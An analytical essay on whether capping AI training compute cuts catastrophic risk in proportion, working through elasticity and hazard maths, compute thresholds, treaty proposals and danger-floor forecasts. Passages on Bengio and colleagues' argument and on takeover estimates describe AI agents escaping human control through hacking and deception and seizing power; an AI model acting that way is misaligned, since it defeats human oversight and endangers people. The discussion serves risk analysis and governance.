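# Does cutting AI training compute cut catastrophic risk in proportion?

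## What the proportionality claim says

A compute cap is a binding limit on the computing power that a developer may use to build AI systems. People who propose such caps argue that less compute should mean less risk. Developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more compute, and a more capable model could do more damage, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. This argument doesn't establish how much a cap of a given size would reduce risk.

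The proportionality claim is that cutting compute by a given percentage cuts catastrophic risk by at least that percentage. Catastrophic risk means the probability, over a stated period, of a disaster such as mass-casualty misuse or irreversible loss of human control over AI. Nobody has measured how that probability changes with compute, so all the evidence on the claim is indirect. The claim is easy to misread because people use "compute", "cut" and "risk" in more than one sense, and whether it is true can depend on which sense is meant.

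### Four limits on compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Training a leading model often takes tens of thousands of such chips.

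Regulators and researchers disagree about what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run on general data, while the recitals to the European Union's AI Act add synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The difference matters for a cap because, by estimates Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, yet in 2024 fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training.

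The simplest limit is a cap on the compute used in each training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Their draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A hardware cap limits the rate of computing but not the total, so a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. At this scale that would be slow. Sixteen of the older A100s, at full rated speed, would need more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Broader hardware limits also restrict the use of finished models, which run on the same chips. The blogger felipecalerof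 objects to moratoriums on data centres for this reason in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*

Most of the compute that goes into AI research never enters a final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only about $500 million of it on the runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If OpenAI had cut those final runs by 90 percent and left everything else alone, its research compute would have fallen by 9 percent. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it shows why capping total research compute differs from capping each run. felipecalerof proposes a yearly cap on each company's total research compute, to slow the discovery of better methods, and a per-run cap so that no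 company can use its whole allowance on one giant model. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, rather than the amount. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

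A reporting threshold lets developers use as much training compute as they like but imposes duties on those who exceed a set amount. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a similar threshold at 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as an initial filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely. That scrutiny may well lower risk, but the proportionality claim does not apply to reporting thresholds because they don't cut compute.

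### The claim in symbols

Let C be the compute that developers would use without a cap, R(C) the catastrophic risk at that level, and k the factor by which the cap cuts compute. The claim is then

R(C/k) ≤ R(C)/k

with everything else, including the date and the methods available, the same on both sides. A halving (k = 2) must remove at least half of the risk, and a tenfold cut at least 90 percent of it.

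On a graph of risk against compute, the claim holds for a given cut if the risk curve at C/k lies on or below the straight line from the origin to the curve's point at C. It holds for every cut if the curve starts at zero and steepens as compute grows. It fails if the curve starts at zero and flattens, or if it is a straight line that starts above zero. Suppose risk is 10 percent, of which 2 percentage points come from causes unrelated to the cap and the other 8 are exactly proportional to compute. Halving compute brings risk to 6 percent, not 5, and a tenfold cut brings it to 2.8 percent, not 1. Risk from models that already exist would, like those 2 points, stay the same when compute is cut.

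Risk elasticity expresses the same idea for small changes, as the percentage change in risk per one percent change in compute. If the elasticity is a constant e, a k-fold cut in compute divides risk by k^e, so the claim holds exactly when e is at least 1. If the elasticity varies, the claim holds when its average over the cut, taken on a logarithmic scale of compute, is at least 1. The claim can therefore fail for a small cut and hold for a large one. This would happen if, for example, risk were flat near today's scale and vanished below some danger floor, the smallest amount of training compute that could produce a catastrophically dangerous model with the methods available at the time.

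The claim that risk falls at all when compute falls is much weaker, since it needs only an elasticity above zero. With an elasticity of one half, for example, a tenfold cut in compute removes 68 percent of the risk. Many people would think that reduction well worth having, but it is far short of the 90 percent that proportionality implies. Caps could therefore be worthwhile even if the proportionality claim is false, and evidence that more compute brings more risk is not enough to establish proportionality.

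In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that the pace of capability research has an elasticity of one half with respect to research compute, so halving the compute leaves about 71 percent of the pace (1/√2). Estimating the effect on risk requires further assumptions about how danger depends on that pace.

### Probability or cumulative hazard

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. For a particular disaster, the severity is roughly fixed, so the risk varies mainly with the likelihood. Likelihood has two common measures, and they do not shrink in proportion to each other.

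The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is P = 1 − e^(−H). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12 and gives a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below the sum because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has occurred in an earlier month.

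The gap becomes large when risk is high. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent.

| Starting probability | Cumulative hazard | Probability after halving the hazard | Half the starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 22.5% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 13.4% | 12.5% |
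| 11.3% | 0.12 | 5.8% | 5.7% |

Proportionality is always harder to satisfy for probability than for hazard. The elasticity of probability with respect to cumulative hazard H is H/(e^H − 1), which is close to 1 when risk is small and about 0.46 when the probability is 75 percent. Starting from 75 percent, hazard would need an elasticity of nearly 2.2 with respect to compute for probability to have an elasticity of 1. For someone who puts the risk at a few percent, the choice between probability and hazard makes little difference.

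Whether risk is measured as a probability or as a cumulative hazard can decide whether the proportionality claim holds. In a heavily hedged worked example, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed race from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that requiring outside risk assessments could lower this to around 40 percent. That is a 47 percent fall in probability and a 63 percent fall in cumulative hazard. If a 50 percent cut in compute had the same effect, the claim would fail on the first measure and pass on the second. Catastrophic risk is defined here as a probability, so the stricter test applies unless hazard is specified.

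### A cut against what?

C in the formula is a forecast of the compute that developers would have used without a cap. Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (updated on 5 November 2026), estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If a government caps training compute at the level of today's largest run, the cap cuts nothing relative to today, but relative to the trend it cuts compute fivefold after one year and 25-fold after two. The proportionality claim then implies that risk after two years is 96 percent lower than it would have been without the cap. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, which puts the two-year cut between 16-fold and 36-fold.

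The trend may not last, either. Epoch AI has noted that growth in training compute had slowed, and expected it to return to trend, "though perhaps not for long". Longer training runs have contributed about 1.4-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach about nine months by around 2027, and that extending them further won't be worthwhile. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces their contribution, fivefold annual growth falls to roughly 3.6-fold, and after two years the frozen cap amounts to a 13-fold cut instead of a 25-fold one.

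Limits on the share of compute that goes to capability research work the opposite way. Gan assumes that a lab at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and that its installed compute doubles every six months. Cutting the share from 50 percent to 5 percent reduces research compute to a tenth of what it would have been at every later date. But after about 20 months of growth, the lab is again doing as much capability research, in absolute terms, as it was just before the limit began.

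The size of the cut also depends on which model is used for comparison. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a 500-fold cut from Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and listed as the largest run then known. It is a fourfold cut from DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model that Scher and colleagues estimated at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The right comparison for the claim is between the world with the cap and the world without it at the same date. A comparison with today would instead show whether people will be safer than they are now. Under a frozen cap they might not be, because better methods keep raising what a fixed amount of compute can do.

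### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More training compute correlates with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They consider none of these correlations perfect, so compute is a crude proxy for risk.

The link from compute to loss is the most regular. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, equations that predict loss from compute, across many sizes of model. Capability follows loss less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. How much risk a capability creates depends largely on things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders,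 and how well institutions cope with an attack.

Elasticities multiply along the chain from compute to risk, and only their product bears directly on proportionality. Halving compute could lower a capability score by only a few percent and still halve the risk, if risk rises steeply enough with capability, so a weak response early in the chain does not refute the claim. A percentage fall in a test score also means little by itself, because such scores have no natural unit.

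Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the chain. Scaling experiments test how loss and capability respond to compute, and efficiency data show how fast that response changes as methods improve. Tests of dangerous capability and behaviour cover part of the link from capability to risk. They check whether a model can help with a weapon or will deceive its operators, but they don't estimate the probability that anyone comes to harm. Probability models and hazard models do estimate that probability, using assumptions where measurements are lacking. Expert argument covers the whole chain. Cases of partial or temporary limits concern the step before the chain, from a written rule to the compute that developers actually use.

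## What researchers have argued about compute and risk

The proposals discussed here usually imply, by choosing to limit compute, that risk falls in proportion to it, but none states this outright. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, found that most proposals for international agreements use training-compute thresholds.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) makes one of the stronger published claims, calling training compute a "sufficiently reliable predictor" of the performance and risks of most existing language models. But compute could predict risk perfectly even if halving it lowered risk by only a tenth. Heim and Koessler make a more limited claim, that a developer who trains with less compute and the same methods will generally get a less capable and therefore less risky model. This requires only that risk falls at least somewhat when compute falls. They also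 note that greater capability may lower the risk of some failures, because more capable models may be more accurate and harder to trick. They say there are no data to show which effect is larger.

### Why danger might rise with compute

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophic risk should grow as developers devote more compute to AI agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals. They are concerned that humans could lose control of these agents, and they argue that more dangerous plans require more compute. Loss of control becomes more likely because an AI can escape human control only if it is good enough at things like hacking and deception. It also becomes more severe, because abilities such as designing bioweapons or controlling robots would let an escaped AI do more damage.

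If these premises are right, risk rises with compute, but they don't determine how steeply. If escape requires some minimum level of skill, halving compute could remove most of the risk from a model just above that level and almost none from a model far above it. Bengio and colleagues think there may be no definite moment when AI reaches human level, and that risk may increase steadily as particular dangerous abilities improve. A steady increase could have an elasticity above or below 1.

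The reduction in risk is closer to proportional if risk includes severity as well as likelihood. Suppose each scales with the square root of compute. A tenfold cut in compute then reduces each to about 32 percent, so expected harm, their product, falls to 10 percent, in proportion to compute. The severity of an irreversible loss of control can vary little, however, so most of the reduction would have to come from likelihood.

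The argument also depends on what developers train. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to become safer with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute should bring the system closer to it. In 2025 this was still a research plan. If they are right, a cap on all AI training would also hold back a kind of AI that more compute makes safer.

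Cutting compute reduces risk in proportion only if risk rises steeply with compute. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, with a "very perceptible" improvement each time. On a logarithmic scale, halving compute undoes only about a sixth of such a step. For risk to fall in proportion across a whole step, it must be at least 70 times as high at the top as at the bottom. Since a probability can't exceed 100 percent, that is impossible if the risk at the bottom is above about 1.4 percent. Someone who thinks models trained with a certain amount of compute carry a 5 percent risk must therefore reject proportionality for any cut to that level from more than 20 times as much compute.

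### What surveys of AI risk measure

Most surveys collect estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, not of how a cut in compute would change that likelihood. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, who were all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with exceptional forecasting records, put it at 0.12 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, yet both groups could believe, without contradicting their estimates, that halving compute would halve the risk.

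A pilot survey by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely extreme events were, including Covid-scale disasters and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. They first gave unconditional estimates, then estimates assuming that growth in effective compute, a measure that combines compute with better methods, had sped up threefold. In the unconditional estimates, the median expert gave every event a probability above 18 percent, while the median superforecaster gave every event less than 0.5 percent. Both groups gave significantly higher estimates when they assumed the speed-up, with similar relative increases.

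That is some evidence that people who disagree about the level of risk can agree about how faster progress would change it. It is weak evidence on whether risk changes in proportion to compute, because the speed-up is far larger than a tripling of compute. It packs six years of growth into two, so if effective compute normally grew tenfold in two years, it would grow 1,000-fold instead. The experts also generally took the speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they were largely estimating the effects of AGI. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

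The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 for its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked them to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

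If a compute cap could turn the rapid scenario into the slow one, and these estimates still applied, the proportionality claim would hold only if the cap cut compute fivefold or less. Training compute grows fivefold in a year on Epoch AI's trend, and one year's growth seems too little to explain such a large difference in what AI can do. If the change required a 100-fold cut, the average elasticity would be about 0.35. These figures are a rough guide, because a world where progress is slow for technical reasons may differ in many ways from one where governments have slowed it.

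Estimates for deliberate slowdowns similarly don't isolate the effect of slower development. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under a plan with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort to prevent it. The nearly 11-fold difference also reflects more safety research and political will. The AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent compare whole strategies too. No survey appears to have asked experts for the risk with and without a specified cap on compute.

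### The case for a cap without a known curve

Supporters of strict caps don't need risk to be proportional to compute if they can find a safe level of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes this approach in defending its draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. A compute limit can apply before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly defends compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk, arguing that tests can't cover every danger an advanced model might pose.

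The MIRI team says nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws can't provide the answer, because they predict loss rather than dangerous abilities and assume that methods and data stay the same. The team therefore calls its limit of 10^24 FLOP a "gamble" that this much compute won't be enough with the methods and data available when the treaty begins. It is also betting that illicit research won't make superintelligence possible below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody would monitor training. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

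This reasoning works only if the limit is below the danger floor. Suppose the floor is 10^25 FLOP, with zero risk below it and a 10 percent risk above it. Cutting the largest run from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP would remove 90 percent of the compute but none of the risk, while cutting it to 10^24 FLOP would remove all of the risk. If the floor were 10^23 FLOP, even that 500-fold cut would not reduce the risk.

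An obvious weakness of a compute limit is that it is hard to know where to set it. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100 chip, might be enough for superintelligence, in which case enforcing a safe limit would be impractical. The comparison to braking in fog also understates the downside of caution. Braking delays a driver a little, but the MIRI team accepts that a limit set too low would give up a great deal of value.

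A fixed compute limit restricts AI capabilities less as training methods improve. The MIRI team imagined its draft treaty taking effect in one to two years, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. On that estimate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would be as capable as one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, which is more than the near-frontier DeepSeek-R1 used. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise argues that a compute limit alone won't pause AI, because algorithms and training data will keep improving.

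Finke also considers how such a limit might end. Governments could increase it in steps as conditions are met, but each step would again raise the question of how much compute is safe. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for safe development.

Miotti's earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets the same limit of 10^24 FLOP and would regulate systems from 10^21 FLOP upwards. In the treaty text, Miotti calls both numbers "imperfect proxies" and expects the compute needed for a dangerous system to fall over time. By the threefold estimate, the limit would have to be about nine times lower in 2025 than in 2023 to allow the same capability, yet MIRI's draft uses the same figure.

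The treaties also differ in how they treat existing models. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI, so the risk from it would remain. Miotti would ban developing, possessing or using any system above the limit. If governments could enforce that, it would reduce the risk from existing models above the limit, which a ban on new training would not affect.

### Compute as a crude proxy

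Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes these results to better data and training techniques. She adds that people are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that governments never justified their compute thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

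These comparisons show that the relationship between compute and capability changes as methods improve. The proportionality claim concerns the effect of compute when methods are held fixed, and the comparisons don't show that this effect is small. Parameter counts are also an imperfect guide to training compute, since developers can train a small model on much more data. Hooker's criticism is a stronger objection to a fixed compute cap that has to work for years than to the proportionality claim.

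Later evidence partly supports Hooker. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the frontier with less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways around a compute threshold, including distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and using more compute when a model answers questions. But large models have also kept growing. Hooker observed in 2024 that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 has since exceeded it fivefold.

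Because compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter and base most restrictions on later tests. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final the rules based on it should be. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this two-stage approach by noting that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Such a filter only needs to rank models roughly by risk, so it could work well even if halving compute barely reduced the danger.

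*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found a clear lack of consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. A fixed threshold also captures more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, enough to strain regulators.

Heim and Koessler's rule implies that compute is a poor basis for a cap, since a ban is about as burdensome and final as regulation can be. The MIRI team would answer that better measures come too late. The disagreement depends largely on whether developers could detect a catastrophic capability and contain the model before it did any harm.

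## Probability models with an unknown danger floor

MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a bet that the danger floor is higher. Assigning probabilities to possible floors gives a curve of risk against compute, where the risk at each amount of compute is the probability that this amount is enough to produce a dangerous model. The shape of that curve determines whether cutting compute cuts risk in proportion.

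### The exact condition

The claim for a k-fold cut is R(C/k) ≤ R(C)/k. Dividing both sides by C/k turns it into

R(C/k)/(C/k) ≤ R(C)/C

Each side of the inequality is now risk per FLOP. The claim holds for every cut (every k above 1) from every starting point if and only if risk per FLOP, R(C)/C, never falls as C rises.

A curve that starts at zero and keeps getting steeper meets this condition, but so do some other curves. For example, risk might be zero up to some floor, jump to 2 percent there, and then double whenever compute doubles. Above the floor, this curve is a straight line, and risk per FLOP never falls. The condition fails wherever risk grows by a smaller factor than compute does.

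Cutting compute can't reduce a probability at least proportionally at every scale, unless the probability is zero everywhere, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose the risk at present compute is 60 percent. If halving compute from twice the present level at least halved the risk, the risk at the doubled level would have to be at least 120 percent. Since it is at most 100 percent, the halving removes at most 40 percent of the risk. The same problem arises whenever the risk at present compute is above 50 percent.

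If the starting risk is lower, proportionality still fails, but only at deeper cuts. This argument doesn't rule out proportionality for cumulative hazard, which has no upper limit.

### What a cut removes when nobody knows the floor

Let T be the danger floor. In the simplest model, training with at least T FLOP leads to catastrophe with a fixed probability q, and training with less never does. The risk is then

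R(C) = q × P(T ≤ C)

The factor q cancels out of every percentage comparison. Two people may disagree about whether a dangerous model would cause a disaster almost certainly or one time in ten, but if they agree on where the floor might be, they must also agree on what share of the risk a given cut removes.

Cutting compute from C to C/k helps only if the floor lies between those two amounts. The share of risk removed is therefore the probability that C/k is too little, given that C is enough. For the proportionality claim to hold, that probability must be at least 1 − 1/k, which is 50 percent for a halving. Someone who can't place the floor even to within a factor of 1,000 will find it hard to believe that it lies in the narrow range between C/2 and C.

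### Estimates of the compute requirement

Nobody has published a well-grounded distribution for the danger floor. The closest substitutes come from forecasts of when AI will transform the economy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

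Cotra compared the requirement with several biological quantities. The simplest is the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on roughly 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. Another quantity, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since neurons appeared. At a typical 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, that is 10^41 FLOP.

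Cotra put most of the weight on the neural network anchors, which assume a model running on about ten times the brain's computation. The compute needed to train such a model depends on the "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. If feedback takes days instead of seconds, each training example requires far more compute. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the framework, and the weights are Cotra's.

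| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person, with an adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after weeks, months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
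| Evolution | AI must repeat the computation of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | n/a | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Their standard deviation is about three orders of magnitude using Cotra's weights and leaving out "none of these", before counting the uncertainty within each anchor.

Several later estimates of the requirement are also high. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, used a median of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms for artificial general intelligence, and called that figure "pretty large". Barnett, in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used scaling laws instead of biology to estimate how much compute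 a model would need to produce long outputs that a trained expert could not distinguish from human work. Their estimate is an upper bound, since other ways to automate the same work may need less compute.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turns this bound into a forecast. It draws a requirement at random many times and counts how often the available compute, adjusted for better methods, exceeds it, which is the same calculation as P(T ≤ C). Because the original figure was an upper bound, Epoch AI shrank the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 5/7 on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement seven orders of magnitude above that point moved to five orders above it. With its default settings, the model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, compared with about 8 percent in Cotra's 2020 model.

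Cotra also revised her own forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), setting a lower threshold for a transformative model. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since such a model would soon lead to better ones. This suggested smaller models and shorter horizons. She also gave explicit weight to a new anchor, in which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

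Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the late dates in Cotra's original forecast mainly to one input. Cotra expected training compute, adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Methods improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Putting the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model brings the forecast for artificial general intelligence forward to 2030.

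According to Astral Codex Ten, the choice of anchors hardly affected the forecast date. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. But the choice matters a great deal for proportionality, because dropping the other anchors makes the distribution much narrower without moving its middle, and risk then responds more steeply to compute. A forecaster can therefore get the date about right and still be badly wrong about how much risk a compute cut removes.

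These distributions also describe the threshold for transforming the economy, not the danger floor. A model might help someone cause a pandemic long before it could transform the economy, or transform the economy without anyone losing control of it. The estimates are more useful for judging how uncertain such forecasts are than for locating the danger floor.

### A floor spread evenly over six orders of magnitude

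As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the danger floor has a log-uniform distribution between 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP, which gives each of the six orders of magnitude the same one-sixth probability. The range is below most of Cotra's medians to allow for better methods since 2020 and for dangers that don't require a transformative model.

Suppose also that without a cap, developers would use 10^27 FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. That is two orders of magnitude above the bottom of the range, so the chance that it is enough to produce a dangerous model is one third. Halving compute lowers it by 0.3 orders of magnitude, which removes 0.3/2, or about 15 percent, of the risk. A tenfold cut removes 50 percent, and a hundredfold cut removes all of it. If a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe 30 percent of the time, the risk is 10 percent without a cap and falls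 to 8.5, 5 and 0 percent with these three cuts.

The claim requires risk to fall by 50 percent when compute is halved, 90 percent when it is cut tenfold and 99 percent when it is cut hundredfold. It fails for the first two cuts and holds for the hundredfold cut. From 10^27 FLOP, it fails for every cut smaller than about 95-fold.

There is a general rule behind these numbers. Let L be the lowest possible requirement and c = C/k the level of the cap. As long as c is at least L and C is below the top of the range, risk is proportional to ln(C/L), and C equals kc, so the claim is

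ln(c/L) ≤ ln(kc/L)/k

Multiplying by k and collecting terms gives (k − 1) ln(c/L) ≤ ln k, or

c ≤ L × k^(1/(k−1))

A k-fold cut in compute reduces risk at least proportionally only if the cap is at most k^(1/(k−1)) times the lowest possible requirement. That multiplier is 2 for a halving, 1.29 for a tenfold cut and about 1.01 for a 500-fold cut. The formula doesn't depend on the highest possible requirement.

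For risk to fall in proportion to compute, a deeper cut has to end closer to L, because less of the original risk can remain. After a 500-fold cut, no more than 0.2 percent can remain, and a cap even 2 percent above L leaves more than that. A halving can end further above L, but it still has to start near the bottom of the range. Cutting from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, halves the risk exactly, and both amounts are well below the estimate for Grok 4.

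For very small cuts, the factor approaches e, about 2.7. The risk elasticity of this distribution is 1/ln(C/L), which is at least 1 only when C is at most e times L. At 10^27 FLOP, the elasticity is about 0.22.

### A bell curve without a lower edge

The hundredfold cut removes all the risk in this example only because the distribution assigns zero probability to a floor below 10^25 FLOP, and few people could justify that much confidence.

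A lognormal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of compute, has no such edge. Its risk elasticity is

φ(z)/(σΦ(z))

Here z is how many standard deviations the logarithm of C lies above the logarithm of the median floor, and it is negative when C is below the median. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to the left of z. The standard deviation σ must be in natural-log units. The formula compares the rate at which extra compute adds probability, φ(z)/σ, with the probability already accumulated, Φ(z).

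A spread of two orders of magnitude means σ = 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6. At the median, the elasticity is then 0.17, and halving compute removes about 12 percent of the risk. Two standard deviations below the median, where compute has a 2.3 percent chance of being enough, the elasticity is about 0.5. It reaches 1 about 4.4 standard deviations below the median, where that chance is less than six in a million. So anyone this unsure about the floor who thinks the risk is large enough to justify a cap has to conclude that small cuts reduce risk less than proportionally.

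The same formula shows how precisely someone must know the floor for a small cut in compute to reduce risk at least in proportion. If the compute has a 50 percent chance of being enough to reach the floor, one standard deviation of uncertainty about the floor can be no more than a factor of about 2.2. The limit rises to a factor of 4.6 at a 16 percent chance and about 11 at 2.3 percent. The biological anchors are far less precise, with a standard deviation of a factor of about 1,000.

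The table compares cuts from 10^27 FLOP under three assumptions about the floor. The lognormal and log-uniform distributions both have a median of 10^28 FLOP, and the lognormal has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

| Cut in compute | Fall in risk the claim requires | Log-uniform floor | Lognormal floor | Floor known to be 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 15% | 16% | 0% |
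| 10-fold | 90% | 50% | 49% | 0% |
| 100-fold | 99% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 500-fold | 99.8% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The two uncertain distributions give nearly the same results for moderate cuts but different results for deep ones. Under the lognormal distribution, a 500-fold cut leaves about a tenth of the risk, roughly 50 times what a proportional reduction would leave. For risk to fall at least in proportion, a cut from 10^27 FLOP would have to be more than 10^15-fold, leaving less compute than one A100 chip performs in a hundredth of a second. The conclusion about very deep cuts therefore depends on the far lower tail of the distribution, where there is the least evidence.

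### A known floor, and what existing models reveal

If people knew exactly where the floor was, a cut that took compute below it would remove all of the modelled risk, and a smaller cut would remove none. The 15 percent in the halving example is the chance that half of 10^27 FLOP is too little to train a dangerous model, given that 10^27 FLOP is enough. It doesn't mean that halving is certain to make the world slightly safer.

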